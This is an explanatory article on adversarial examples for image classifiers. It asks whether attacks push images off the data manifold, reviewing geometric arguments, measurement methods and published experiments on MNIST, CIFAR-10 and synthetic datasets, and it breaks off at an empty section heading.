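# The manifold view of adversarial examples: whether attacks leave the data distribution

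## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a neural network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, added a faint pattern of noise, and got the label "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers altered the text of e-mails to get them past spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" after finding that surprisingly small changes could fool every network they studied. For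 each image, they could compute a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it.

The cause of adversarial examples is still in dispute. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several proposed explanations, including that networks are too nonlinear, that they are too linear, that they had too few training examples, and that they rely on fragile features of the image. Another proposed explanation is that natural images occupy only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible images, and an attack pushes an image off that region. The network would then fail because its training did not determine what its output should be there.

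### Logits, margins and decision boundaries

An image classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a class. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

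pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Softmax converts logits of 5, 3 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying all three by ten doesn't change the predicted class but raises the top probability to almost 1, so a high softmax confidence can reflect only the scale of the logits.

The margin is a more direct measure of how secure a decision is. If k is the correct class, the margin is zₖ minus the largest of the other logits, here 5 − 3 = 2. It is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between a pair of classes as the set of inputs where the two logits are equal. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched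 for the shortest step to the boundary, then for the shortest step at right angles to the first, and continued through dozens of mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close between these directions too, so an ordinary photograph has misclassified inputs nearby in a great many directions. Because the search is approximate, the true distances could be shorter than those measured, but not longer.

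### What counts as an adversarial example

Take an input x with correct class k, which the classifier gets right, and a perturbation δ of the same size as x. In the form that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, x + δ is an adversarial example if

- the largest logit at x + δ belongs to some class other than k,
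- the size of δ, written ‖δ‖, is at most a budget ε, and
- x + δ is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The true class of x + δ must also still be k, but this condition has no formula. Researchers handle it by choosing ε so small that a person would hardly notice the change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the set of allowed perturbations as a rough stand-in for perceptual similarity. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that produced it.

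The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm, and most papers use one of two. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may move every value up or down by up to eight steps.

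If such a perturbation changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, its L2 length is √3072 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74. A change in a single colour value from 0 to 1 has an L2 length of only 1 but is about 32 times the L-infinity budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the customary L2 budget on CIFAR-10 as 0.5, less than a third of 1.74. By comparison, two images of pure random noise are about 22.6 apart in L2. Whether an attack moves an image "far" from natural data therefore depends on the norm and on what the distance is compared with.

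### Attacks and robust accuracy

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to make small. The gradient shows, for every number in the image, whether raising it would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes a single step of the full budget in that direction:

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

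Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside.

Either method can fail and make a network seem more robust than it is. For instance, very large logits can push the softmax probability so close to 1 that computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to move in. To make testing more reliable, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and the measured robustness fell by more than 10% for 13 of them.

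Such tests measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may yet be found. For example, the MeanSparse entry on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which drops to 73.10% once an attack suited to that defence is counted.

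On the leaderboard, as of April 2026, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% on images attacked with a budget of 8/255. The leading entry, from 2024, had 93.68% and 73.71%. It used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as (or instead of) clean ones, with 300 million synthetic images added to the training set.

### The data manifold

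If all the data lie on a circle of radius 1 in the plane, each point takes two numbers to write down, so the ambient dimension is 2. A point confined to the circle can only move forwards or backwards along it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. At the rightmost point of the circle, the tangent direction, which runs along the curve, is straight up, and the normal direction, which is perpendicular to it, is straight right. A step of 0.1 from there in the normal direction ends 0.1 away from the circle. The same step in the tangent direction ends only about 0.005 away, and this small gap arises because the circle bends.

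The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in a space of many more dimensions. A 32-by-32 grid of random colours looks like static, and practically never like a frog or a truck. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) uses the example of faces, which occupy a small subset of all possible pixel arrays. Moving along that subset changes the expression or pose while the image remains a face. Such changes are tangent to the manifold, while a small amount of pixel noise is mostly normal, or perpendicular, to it. For CIFAR-10 the ambient dimension is 3,072, while Salvatore and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 20 for the natural images of a class.

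If those figures are roughly right, about 3,050 of the 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions at any image are normal to the manifold. A random perturbation then has, on average, under 1% of its squared length along the manifold, so almost any change not designed to stay on the manifold will leave it.

In mathematics, a manifold has the same dimension everywhere and does not cross itself. Serban and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers allow both crossings and changes of dimension, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* warns that the field uses the term loosely. Nobody has an equation for the manifold of, for example, cat photographs. Anyone who measures a distance to such a manifold must use an approximation, such as a set of nearby training images or a generative model (a network that has learned to produce natural-looking images), and the accuracy of the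 measurement depends on how good the approximation is.

### The off-manifold hypothesis

The geometric explanation combines four premises that can stand or fall separately:

1. Natural data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension than the input space.
2. Adversarial perturbations take an input off that manifold.
3. Networks misclassify the perturbed input because it is off the manifold, where training did not constrain them.
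4. A detector can therefore catch attacks by measuring how far an input lies from natural data.

The third of these does not follow from the second, as experiments from 2013 already show. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) were enough to make it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. By the arithmetic above, random noise should also move an image off the manifold, so leaving the manifold cannot by itself explain the errors, and the direction must matter. A supporter of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that training constrains the network less in some normal directions than in others, but still needs to explain which directions and why.

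The claim that attacked images can be detected because they leave the manifold is also partly independent of the claim that leaving it causes the network to fail. Attacked images might be recognisably off the manifold even if the network fails for some other reason. Detection might also fail even if leaving the manifold is the whole cause, either because the available approximations of the manifold are too crude to pick up a shift of eight colour steps, or because an attacker who knows the detector can search for a perturbation that evades it.

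The hypothesis took a few years to reach this form. Szegedy and colleagues used the word "manifold" for one that the network represents, and they placed adversarial examples in low-probability "pockets" within it that random sampling would rarely hit. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line but are almost surely missed by a random draw. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), objected that the analogy doesn't explain why training should produce anything so strange. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary and found it close by throughout large, continuous regions, which also counts against very fine pockets.

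*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contains a remark closer to the later hypothesis. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake at "points in space that do not have high probability in the data distribution". They explained adversarial examples, however, by arguing that networks respond too linearly to their inputs.

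In 2018, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, listed the idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold among the common hypotheses. It cited the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, and three defences based on the idea. Two of these, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, use a generative model to replace a suspect image with a similar, more natural one before it is classified. Other researchers built detectors for adversarial examples. A survey by Serban and colleagues the same year grouped this work under the "not i.i.d." hypothesis, which holds that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than the training data. They granted that some of the detectors worked to a degree, but they knew of no study showing that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

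## Whether standard attacks leave the data manifold

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) reported that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles. It also claimed that adversarial examples have zero probability under the data distribution, whereas the work on PixelDefend had claimed only a low probability. Researchers often conflate these two claims.

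### Four senses of leaving the distribution

An attacked image could be

- off the manifold, if its distance from the surface of natural images is greater than zero,
- outside the support, if it lies in a region where the distribution places no data at all,
- in a region of low density, if natural images are much rarer per unit of volume there than around ordinary data, or
- atypical, if some measurable property of it, such as its noise level, falls outside the range that samples from the distribution normally show.

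When the data lie exactly on a manifold and cover all of it, "off the manifold" and "outside the support" mean the same thing. Density is then of no use, because a surface has no volume. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that away from the manifold, the probability of an image given its class is zero or undefined for every class, so even perfect knowledge of the data would not determine the right label there.

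A camera sensor adds a small random error to every colour value in a real photograph. Suppose this error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one colour step, 1/255, and ignore the limits of 0 and 1. Gaussian noise can take any value, so the noisy distribution has a positive density everywhere, as *Improving the Euclidean Diffusion Generation of Manifold Data* (2025) explains for manifold data in general. Its support is therefore the whole space, and no image, adversarial or not, lies outside it. But almost every clean photograph is now off the manifold. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an L2 length of about √3072/255 ≈ 0.22, nearly all of it perpendicular to the manifold, and this length varies by only about 0.003 between photographs. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the resulting shape as a tube around the manifold, in which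 the density changes sharply in normal directions and slowly in tangent ones.

An image inside the tube can also be atypical despite having high density. The density is highest at the centre, where the noise is zero, but a noise-free image almost never occurs, even though it is on the manifold and inside the support.

Adding a perturbation of length 0.3, perpendicular to both the manifold and the noise, to an ordinary noisy photograph raises its distance from the manifold from 0.22 to √(0.22² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.37. That increase is about fifty times the normal variation in distance. The result is atypical and has a low density, but it remains within the support. An attacker could instead add an adversarial perturbation of length 0.22 to a noise-free image. The perturbed image would have the same density and distance from the manifold as an ordinary photograph, because the perturbation differs from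 ordinary noise only in direction, which affects neither quantity.

Most experiments have tested the first of the four claims, which concerns distance from the manifold. Clean images can also have a non-zero distance, so the measured distance of an attacked image means little without the distance of clean images and the method's error for comparison.

### Methods of measuring the distance

The most reliable measurements come from artificial data. Stutz and colleagues made a dataset called FONTS by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them at random. To measure how far an attacked image was from the manifold, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that produced the closest image. This search can overestimate the distance if it stops too early, but it can't underestimate it. Stutz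 and colleagues ran it for 100 steps and found that more steps brought no improvement.

No such program exists for photographs, so researchers usually use an autoencoder instead, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. All the images it can produce form a surface, which serves as a model of the manifold. Stutz and colleagues also used a VAE-GAN, a variant in which a second network pushes the rebuilt images to look realistic.

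The rebuilt image never matches the original exactly, and the mismatch can be much larger than an attack. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel report average L2 errors of 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. Their attacks on these datasets had L2 budgets of 2, 0.5 and 2, respectively. On these figures, a clean CIFAR-10 photograph is about 16 times further from the modelled manifold than an attack could move it. The error figures are in some doubt, because the appendix that reports them also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001 for CIFAR-10. If that is an average over colour values, the L2 error could be at most 0.55, which is still slightly more than the attack budget of 0.5.

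A third method fits a flat patch to nearby training images. For EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues found the 50 training images nearest to each attacked image, then measured the attacked image's distance from the flat space these neighbours span around the clean original. The clean image has a distance of zero by construction. In their supplement they centred the patch on the average of the neighbours instead, which gave clean images a nonzero distance too, and attacked images were still clearly farther away. Both versions need the original image, so neither could serve as a detector. A flat patch also introduces error where the manifold bends between neighbours. That error matters less here than it would on CIFAR-10, because the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 usual on CIFAR-10.

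A generative model can also assign each image a likelihood, but likelihood measures density, so its units cannot be compared with those of an attack's length.

### The random-direction baseline

Stutz and colleagues measured how far 4,377 adversarial examples on FONTS were from the data manifold. The nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the distance was roughly the length of the perturbation. They found the same for 3,837 adversarial examples on EMNIST and concluded that attacks leave the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction.

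Random noise would do the same, because in n ambient dimensions a random direction has a component along a k-dimensional manifold of only about √(k/n) of its length. For the CIFAR-10 figures given earlier, the component along the manifold is about 8% of the length and the perpendicular component is 99.7%. FONTS images have 784 pixels and six parameters for shift, shear, scale and rotation, so a random perturbation would end up at a distance from the manifold of about 99.6% of its length. For the 50-neighbour patches on EMNIST, the figure is about 97%. The FONTS result still shows that attacks don't work by slightly rotating or shifting a letter, but it can't show whether they moved the image closer to another letter, because the search held the letter fixed.

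The supplement to the same work gives an argument for a stronger prediction. If training has brought the loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold around an image, the loss is nearly constant there. A function that is constant along a surface has no slope in any tangent direction, so its gradient is perpendicular to the surface. An attack that follows the gradient would therefore have a smaller share of its length along the manifold than random noise does.

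Shamir and colleagues tested this by splitting perturbations from an L2 version of PGD into a part within the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it. To find the tangent directions, they slightly changed each number in an autoencoder's code and recorded how the rebuilt image changed. The table below restates their results as shares of each perturbation's length and adds rows marked "linear", which show what a simple calculation predicts.

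| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient / tangent dimensions | 784 / 16 | 3,072 / 128 | 150,528 / 3,584 |
| Length along manifold, random direction | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Length along manifold, attack | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Effect on logits of the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| The same, linear | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Length of attack confined to tangent space, relative to ordinary attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
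| The same, linear | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks had slightly less of their length along the manifold than a random direction would. On ImageNet they had slightly more, and on MNIST nearly twice as much. Shamir and colleagues suggest the MNIST result may be because even a linear classifier can classify MNIST digits. So the prediction that the gradient is unusually perpendicular to the manifold holds only on CIFAR-10, and only weakly. The autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet covered just two classes each, and Shamir and colleagues say that these autoencoders' tangent spaces may have too many dimensions.

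They put more weight on the remaining measurements. The on-manifold part of a perturbation, applied alone, produced only 2% to 8% of the change in the logits, while the off-manifold part was almost enough by itself to change the predicted class. An attack confined to the tangent space had to be several times longer than an ordinary one to succeed, while an attack confined to the normal directions had to be only 1% to 3% longer. They concluded that networks' predictions respond mainly to off-manifold changes.

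That conclusion is correct, but it follows almost entirely from the shares of length. Suppose a network's logits change linearly with the input and an attack follows the gradient. If a share s of the attack's length lies along the manifold, that part accounts for s² of the attack's effect, and an attack confined to the tangent space must be 1/s times as long to have the same effect. The "linear" rows show these predictions, which are close to every measured value. The same calculation predicts that an attack confined to the normal directions need be only 2% to 4% longer. If the gradient had pointed in a random direction, attacks confined to the tangent space would have needed to be about 7, 5 and 6.5 times as long. Tangent-space attacks are weak largely because so few of the available directions are tangent to the manifold, and the gap can arise even if the network is not especially fragile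 off the manifold.

The two parts of a perturbation look different. When an attack turned an "8" into a "2", the part along the manifold darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8, and when an attack turned a plane into a ship, this part colored the grass blue. The part perpendicular to the manifold was hard to interpret. These were L2 attacks, which keep the direction of the gradient. An L-infinity attack enlarges even the smallest useful changes to the full budget, so its perturbation spreads over the background and looks more like noise.

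Srinivas and colleagues found more direct evidence that classifiers are more sensitive in normal directions. They projected random perturbations onto or away from an autoencoder's tangent space and measured how much perturbations of the same size changed the output of a CIFAR-10 network. Off-manifold noise changed the output of ordinary networks more. For small perturbations, this test compares the average slope per tangent direction with the average slope per normal direction, so the result means that the gradient has less of its length along the manifold than a random vector would. This agrees with the small difference that Shamir and colleagues found on the same dataset. After moderate robustness training, the networks were less sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, so greater sensitivity in normal directions is not a fixed property of classifiers.

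Both of these results depend on an autoencoder's tangent space, but the basic claim that attacks leave the manifold doesn't. Paiton and colleagues found the decision boundary close in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions, which can't all fit into a tangent space of about 20 dimensions. For 50 unit-length directions, the squared lengths of their projections onto that space add up to at most about 20. On average, then, at least about 60% of the squared length of these perturbations lies off the manifold, however the manifold is oriented.

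### Random noise of the same size

Random noise moves an image about as far off the manifold as an attack of the same length, yet noise caused no errors in the 2013 experiment on MNIST. Geometry explains much of the difference. In an input space with n dimensions, a random vector has about 1/√n of its length along any given direction, such as the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, that fraction is about 1/55, so in a network that responds linearly, noise would need to be roughly 55 times as long as an attack along the gradient to shift the logits as much.

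Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran a controlled version of the comparison. Their Squiggles dataset consists of 60-by-60 images of a single curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into the curve, the image and the correct label. Changing the code keeps the image on the manifold, and the program can compute the new label. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on about 66 million of these images, showing it each image only once. It reached 98.75% accuracy on new images.

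A PGD attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, which they describe as very hard to spot, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. They then attacked the latent code with nine budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

The size of a change to the code isn't comparable with the size of a change to the pixels, and the on-manifold attack has fewer directions to work with. The program computes the image from 100 points on the curve, so the manifold has at most 200 tangent directions in the 3,600-dimensional pixel space. If that were the only reason for the gap, larger steps should have made up for it, but they didn't. Larger changes to the code more often changed the correct label too, and could make the curves easier to classify. This result goes further than the projection experiments because it shows a network that is right nearly everywhere on the manifold and wrong at points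 very close to it.

The two kinds of attack also caused different kinds of mistakes. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from the true boundary, where a small change to the code makes the curve start or stop crossing itself. About 6% of ordinary test images were within the smallest distance they measured, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. Attacks on the code mostly caused errors on curves closer to the true boundary than usual, which people also find difficult. Kindermans and Staats call these errors excusable. Attacks on the pixels succeeded on almost any curve, including those with a large, obvious loop.

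In a further experiment, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. The noise had an average length of 4.8, or 32 times the attack budget, so the attacked images lay well within the range that training covered. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and they concluded that the off-manifold hypothesis could explain 92% of the successful attacks.

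This conclusion is probably too strong. Training with noise also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general, which would reduce the success of attacks whatever their cause. PGD also remained much more effective than Gaussian noise of the same length, although Kindermans and Staats note that the two kinds of image were equally likely. The direction of the change mattered here even at equal distance and density, as in the sensor-noise example above.

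They were also cautious about extending the result to photographs. At a resolution of 120 by 120, with the attack budget doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, the noise-trained network had 88.52% accuracy under attack. Similar training had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They expected the amount of data needed to grow with the number of dimensions, because the volume around the manifold grows quickly with dimension.

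### Diffusion models as a model of the manifold

Since 2023, several groups have used diffusion models where earlier work used autoencoders. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images, and can generate new images by starting from pure noise. Its output also gives an estimate of the score, the direction in which the logarithm of the density rises fastest. For manifold data with a small amount of noise of standard deviation σ, the score at a point x near the surface is approximately

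(nearest point on the manifold − x) / σ²

The length of the score, multiplied by σ², is therefore an estimate of the distance to the manifold. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that the score is short for clean images and grows with the strength of an adversarial perturbation, and presents this as a sign that attacks move images away from the high-density region. But the formula predicts that random noise also lengthens the score. A long score therefore supports the claim that attacks leave the manifold, but doesn't distinguish them from harmless perturbations of the same length.

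The result also depends on the noise level. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) reports that at a noise level of zero, the score is typically not well trained outside the data manifold, where it is needed to measure an attack. A high noise level avoids this problem, but the score then describes a heavily blurred version of the data. Srinivas and colleagues, who used the score as a reference for what gradients should look like, chose a level of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, many times the usual attack budget of 8/255. *Be Tangential to Manifold* also shows how to obtain tangent directions without an autoencoder. The score changes slowly when x moves a small step along the manifold and quickly when the step is perpendicular to it. With a learned score, this separation is only approximate.

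A diffusion model can also be used as a projector, by adding some noise to an attacked image and letting the model remove it. The distance the image moves would measure how far the attack had gone only if the model returned the image to the nearest point on the manifold. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that the model instead moves attacked images farther from the clean originals. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at a budget of 8/255, which put them at an average L2 distance of 1.08 from the originals. After the diffusion model processed them, the distance was 3.64, or 2.81 for a version without internal randomness. A standard measure of visual similarity also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796 in the first case. The distance increased in the same way when they started from uniform random noise instead of an attack. The output may well look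 natural, but it is a different image from the original, and the projection error is about three times the length of the attack.

Most of this error comes from the noise the model adds. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise and processed many slightly different versions of the same image, the versions' average distance from their centre shrank from about 1.00 to 0.24. They attribute this to the model compressing off-manifold differences while largely preserving on-manifold ones. An exact projection onto a 20-dimensional tangent space would have reduced random differences to about 0.08, so either the model keeps some off-manifold variation or its manifold has more than 20 dimensions.

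*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), a study of reconstructing a classifier's training data, used an image generator as the model of the manifold. It computed the cosine of the angle between the classifier's loss gradient and the generator's tangent space. This cosine is the share of the gradient's length that lies along the manifold, the same quantity as in the table above. It stayed low throughout for models with standard training. According to the paper, random vectors also have a non-zero share, so the cosine should be compared with √(k/n), not zero.

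### Proximity to class manifolds in hidden layers

A network's decision depends on how its layers represent an image, and a small change in the pixels could become a large one in later layers. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) tracked attacked images through the hidden layers of two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. At each layer, they found an attacked image's nearest neighbours among training images of the correct class and the wrongly predicted class, and counted how many belonged to each.

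In the early layers, most of an adversarial example's neighbours usually came from the correct class. With PGD under an L-infinity limit, almost all of them came from the wrong class after several layers in two of the three networks, but only at the end in the third. With attacks that minimise the L1 or L2 norm, most neighbours often still came from the correct class near the last hidden layer, even though the network misclassified the example. Pócoš and colleagues concluded that some adversarial examples never leave the neighbourhood of the correct class.

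Perturbation size could explain part of this difference. On CIFAR-10 the PGD perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for the attack that minimises the L2 norm. That attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so it makes sense that its results stay near the correct class.

Pócoš and colleagues also examined whether attacked images form a separate group. In two-dimensional maps of the hidden layers, the attacked images mixed with ordinary test images in most layers and separated somewhat towards the final layers, again most clearly for PGD. Noise patterns that the networks assigned to a class with at least 95% confidence stayed well apart from the test images in every layer. A numerical measure of mixing was consistent with the maps on MNIST but was too unstable to use on CIFAR-10.

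Attacked images could still be off the manifold, because a small perpendicular step barely changes the distance to neighbours. Suppose the nearest other image is 8 units away in L2. A perpendicular perturbation of length 0.3 increases that distance to about 8.006, and one of length 1.46 increases it to about 8.13. Attacked images are therefore close to natural data when measured by distance to neighbours, unlike the noise patterns.

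Detecting such a step requires looking at the directions in which natural data rarely vary. *GeoDetect* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. It reports that the embeddings of attacked images have more of their squared length in the directions in which clean embeddings vary least. The paper assumes that clean embeddings lie close to a manifold, and derives an optimal attack that shrinks an embedding along the directions in which clean data vary most and leaves the other directions nearly unchanged. Because the paper measures distances between embeddings, these could be large even if the change in the pixels was no more perpendicular to the image manifold than random noise. Running images with random noise of equal size through the same encoder would show how much of the effect is specific to attacks.

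## Why a network can be right on the manifold and fragile off it

The Squiggles network was right nearly everywhere on the manifold and wrong at points very close to it. Ordinary training doesn't rule this out. Li, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* that if all the data lie on a manifold, a classifier's training loss and test accuracy depend only on its values there. Adding any function that is zero on the manifold changes neither, but it can change the classifier's predictions right beside the manifold.

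This explains how a network can be fragile, but not why training reliably produces fragile networks. The proposed explanations disagree mainly about whether the directions perpendicular to the data manifold carry information about the class.

### Weights that training never changes

Networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, so a linear classifier is a useful first model. The two classes are labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes f(x) = w · x, where w holds one weight per input number, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The loss on a training input x depends on w only through w · x, so by the chain rule its gradient with respect to w is a multiple of x. Gradient descent therefore changes w only by adding multiples of training inputs.

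Now suppose all the inputs lie in a flat subspace through the origin. Any sum of multiples of these inputs also lies in the subspace. If we split w into a tangent part w_T, inside the subspace, and a normal part w_N, perpendicular to it, training changes only w_T. w_N keeps its random initial value however long training lasts, and it doesn't affect the loss because w_N · x is zero for every training input.

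For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with a 20-dimensional subspace and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, w_N has length about 0.1 × √3052 ≈ 5.5. Suppose that after training w_T has length 1 and some input has an output of 2. The shortest step along the data that flips its label has length 2. In the normal direction, a step of length 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36 is enough, even if the classifier is right about every input in the subspace. Changing every value by about 0.008, or two colour steps, would also be enough. Random noise of length 0.36 typically shifts the output by only about 0.04, so this classifier would also be robust to noise but fragile to attacks.

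The calculation suggests two remedies, smaller initial weights and weight decay. With an initial standard deviation of 0.01, w_N has a length of 0.55 and the label flips at a distance of 3.6, which is farther than the distance needed along the data. Weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step. Training on the data restores w_T but not w_N. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, w_N loses nine tenths of its length in about 46,000 steps.

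The derivation assumes that the data lie exactly in a subspace and that training uses plain gradient descent, with or without momentum. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, so they can push w out of the subspace. Real images also have some sensor noise in every direction, which gives w_N a gradient. But noise of one colour step per value shifts the output by only about 5.5/255 ≈ 0.02, so shrinking w_N reduces the training loss very little. It would be a more serious problem if the small variations outside the subspace were related to the class, because using them would then reduce the loss.

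### The same effect in two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for a simple neural network. Its output is

N(x) = u₁ · max(w₁ · x, 0) + … + u_m · max(w_m · x, 0)

with m hidden neurons. Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and stays fixed, so training changes only the vectors wᵢ. Their entries start with a variance of 1/d, where d is the ambient dimension. The data lie in a subspace with ℓ normal directions. As in the linear case, the normal part of each wᵢ never changes.

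Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the slope in normal directions. If k of the m neurons are active (have a positive input) at a point x in the subspace, the normal part of the gradient at x has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half the neurons active and the dimensions used above, the bound is about 0.5.

A steep slope at a point doesn't guarantee that the output changes sign nearby, so a further theorem gives a perturbation that flips the sign. For an input with a positive output, the perturbation points along the sum of the normal parts of the neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum of the normal parts of the others. This increases the activity of neurons that lower the output without increasing that of neurons that raise it. The same direction works for many inputs. Because it consists entirely of weights that training doesn't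 change, an attacker who knew the initial weights and the data subspace could compute it before training began.

The length of this perturbation is at most 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current class. This bound is very loose at the size of CIFAR-10. If the output is 2 and k′ is a quarter of the neurons, the bound is about 91, while the two most distant possible images are 55 apart. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), so a network with these dimensions can have at most eight hidden neurons. The result is mainly informative for very large d, where a trained network's outputs grow much more slowly than the length of a typical input.

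The initial weights in the theorem are also smaller than in the linear example. A variance of 1/3072, or a standard deviation of about 0.018, would give w_N a length of about 1 and put the boundary about 2 away in either direction. So the leftover weights are enough to make the classifier fragile off the data, but how fragile depends heavily on their initial scale.

Melamed and colleagues show that the two remedies suggested by the linear case, a smaller initialisation or a large enough L2 penalty on the weights, make these networks more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data. Their experiments suggest that the effects might extend to deeper networks. But weight decay is already routine in training image classifiers, and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks still have a robust accuracy of about zero. Either the usual amount of weight decay is too small or leftover weights are not the main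 problem.

The assumption about the data is a reason to suspect the latter. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, as evidence that the data are close to a low-dimensional subspace. But a network can still learn from the remaining 5%.

### The number of normal directions

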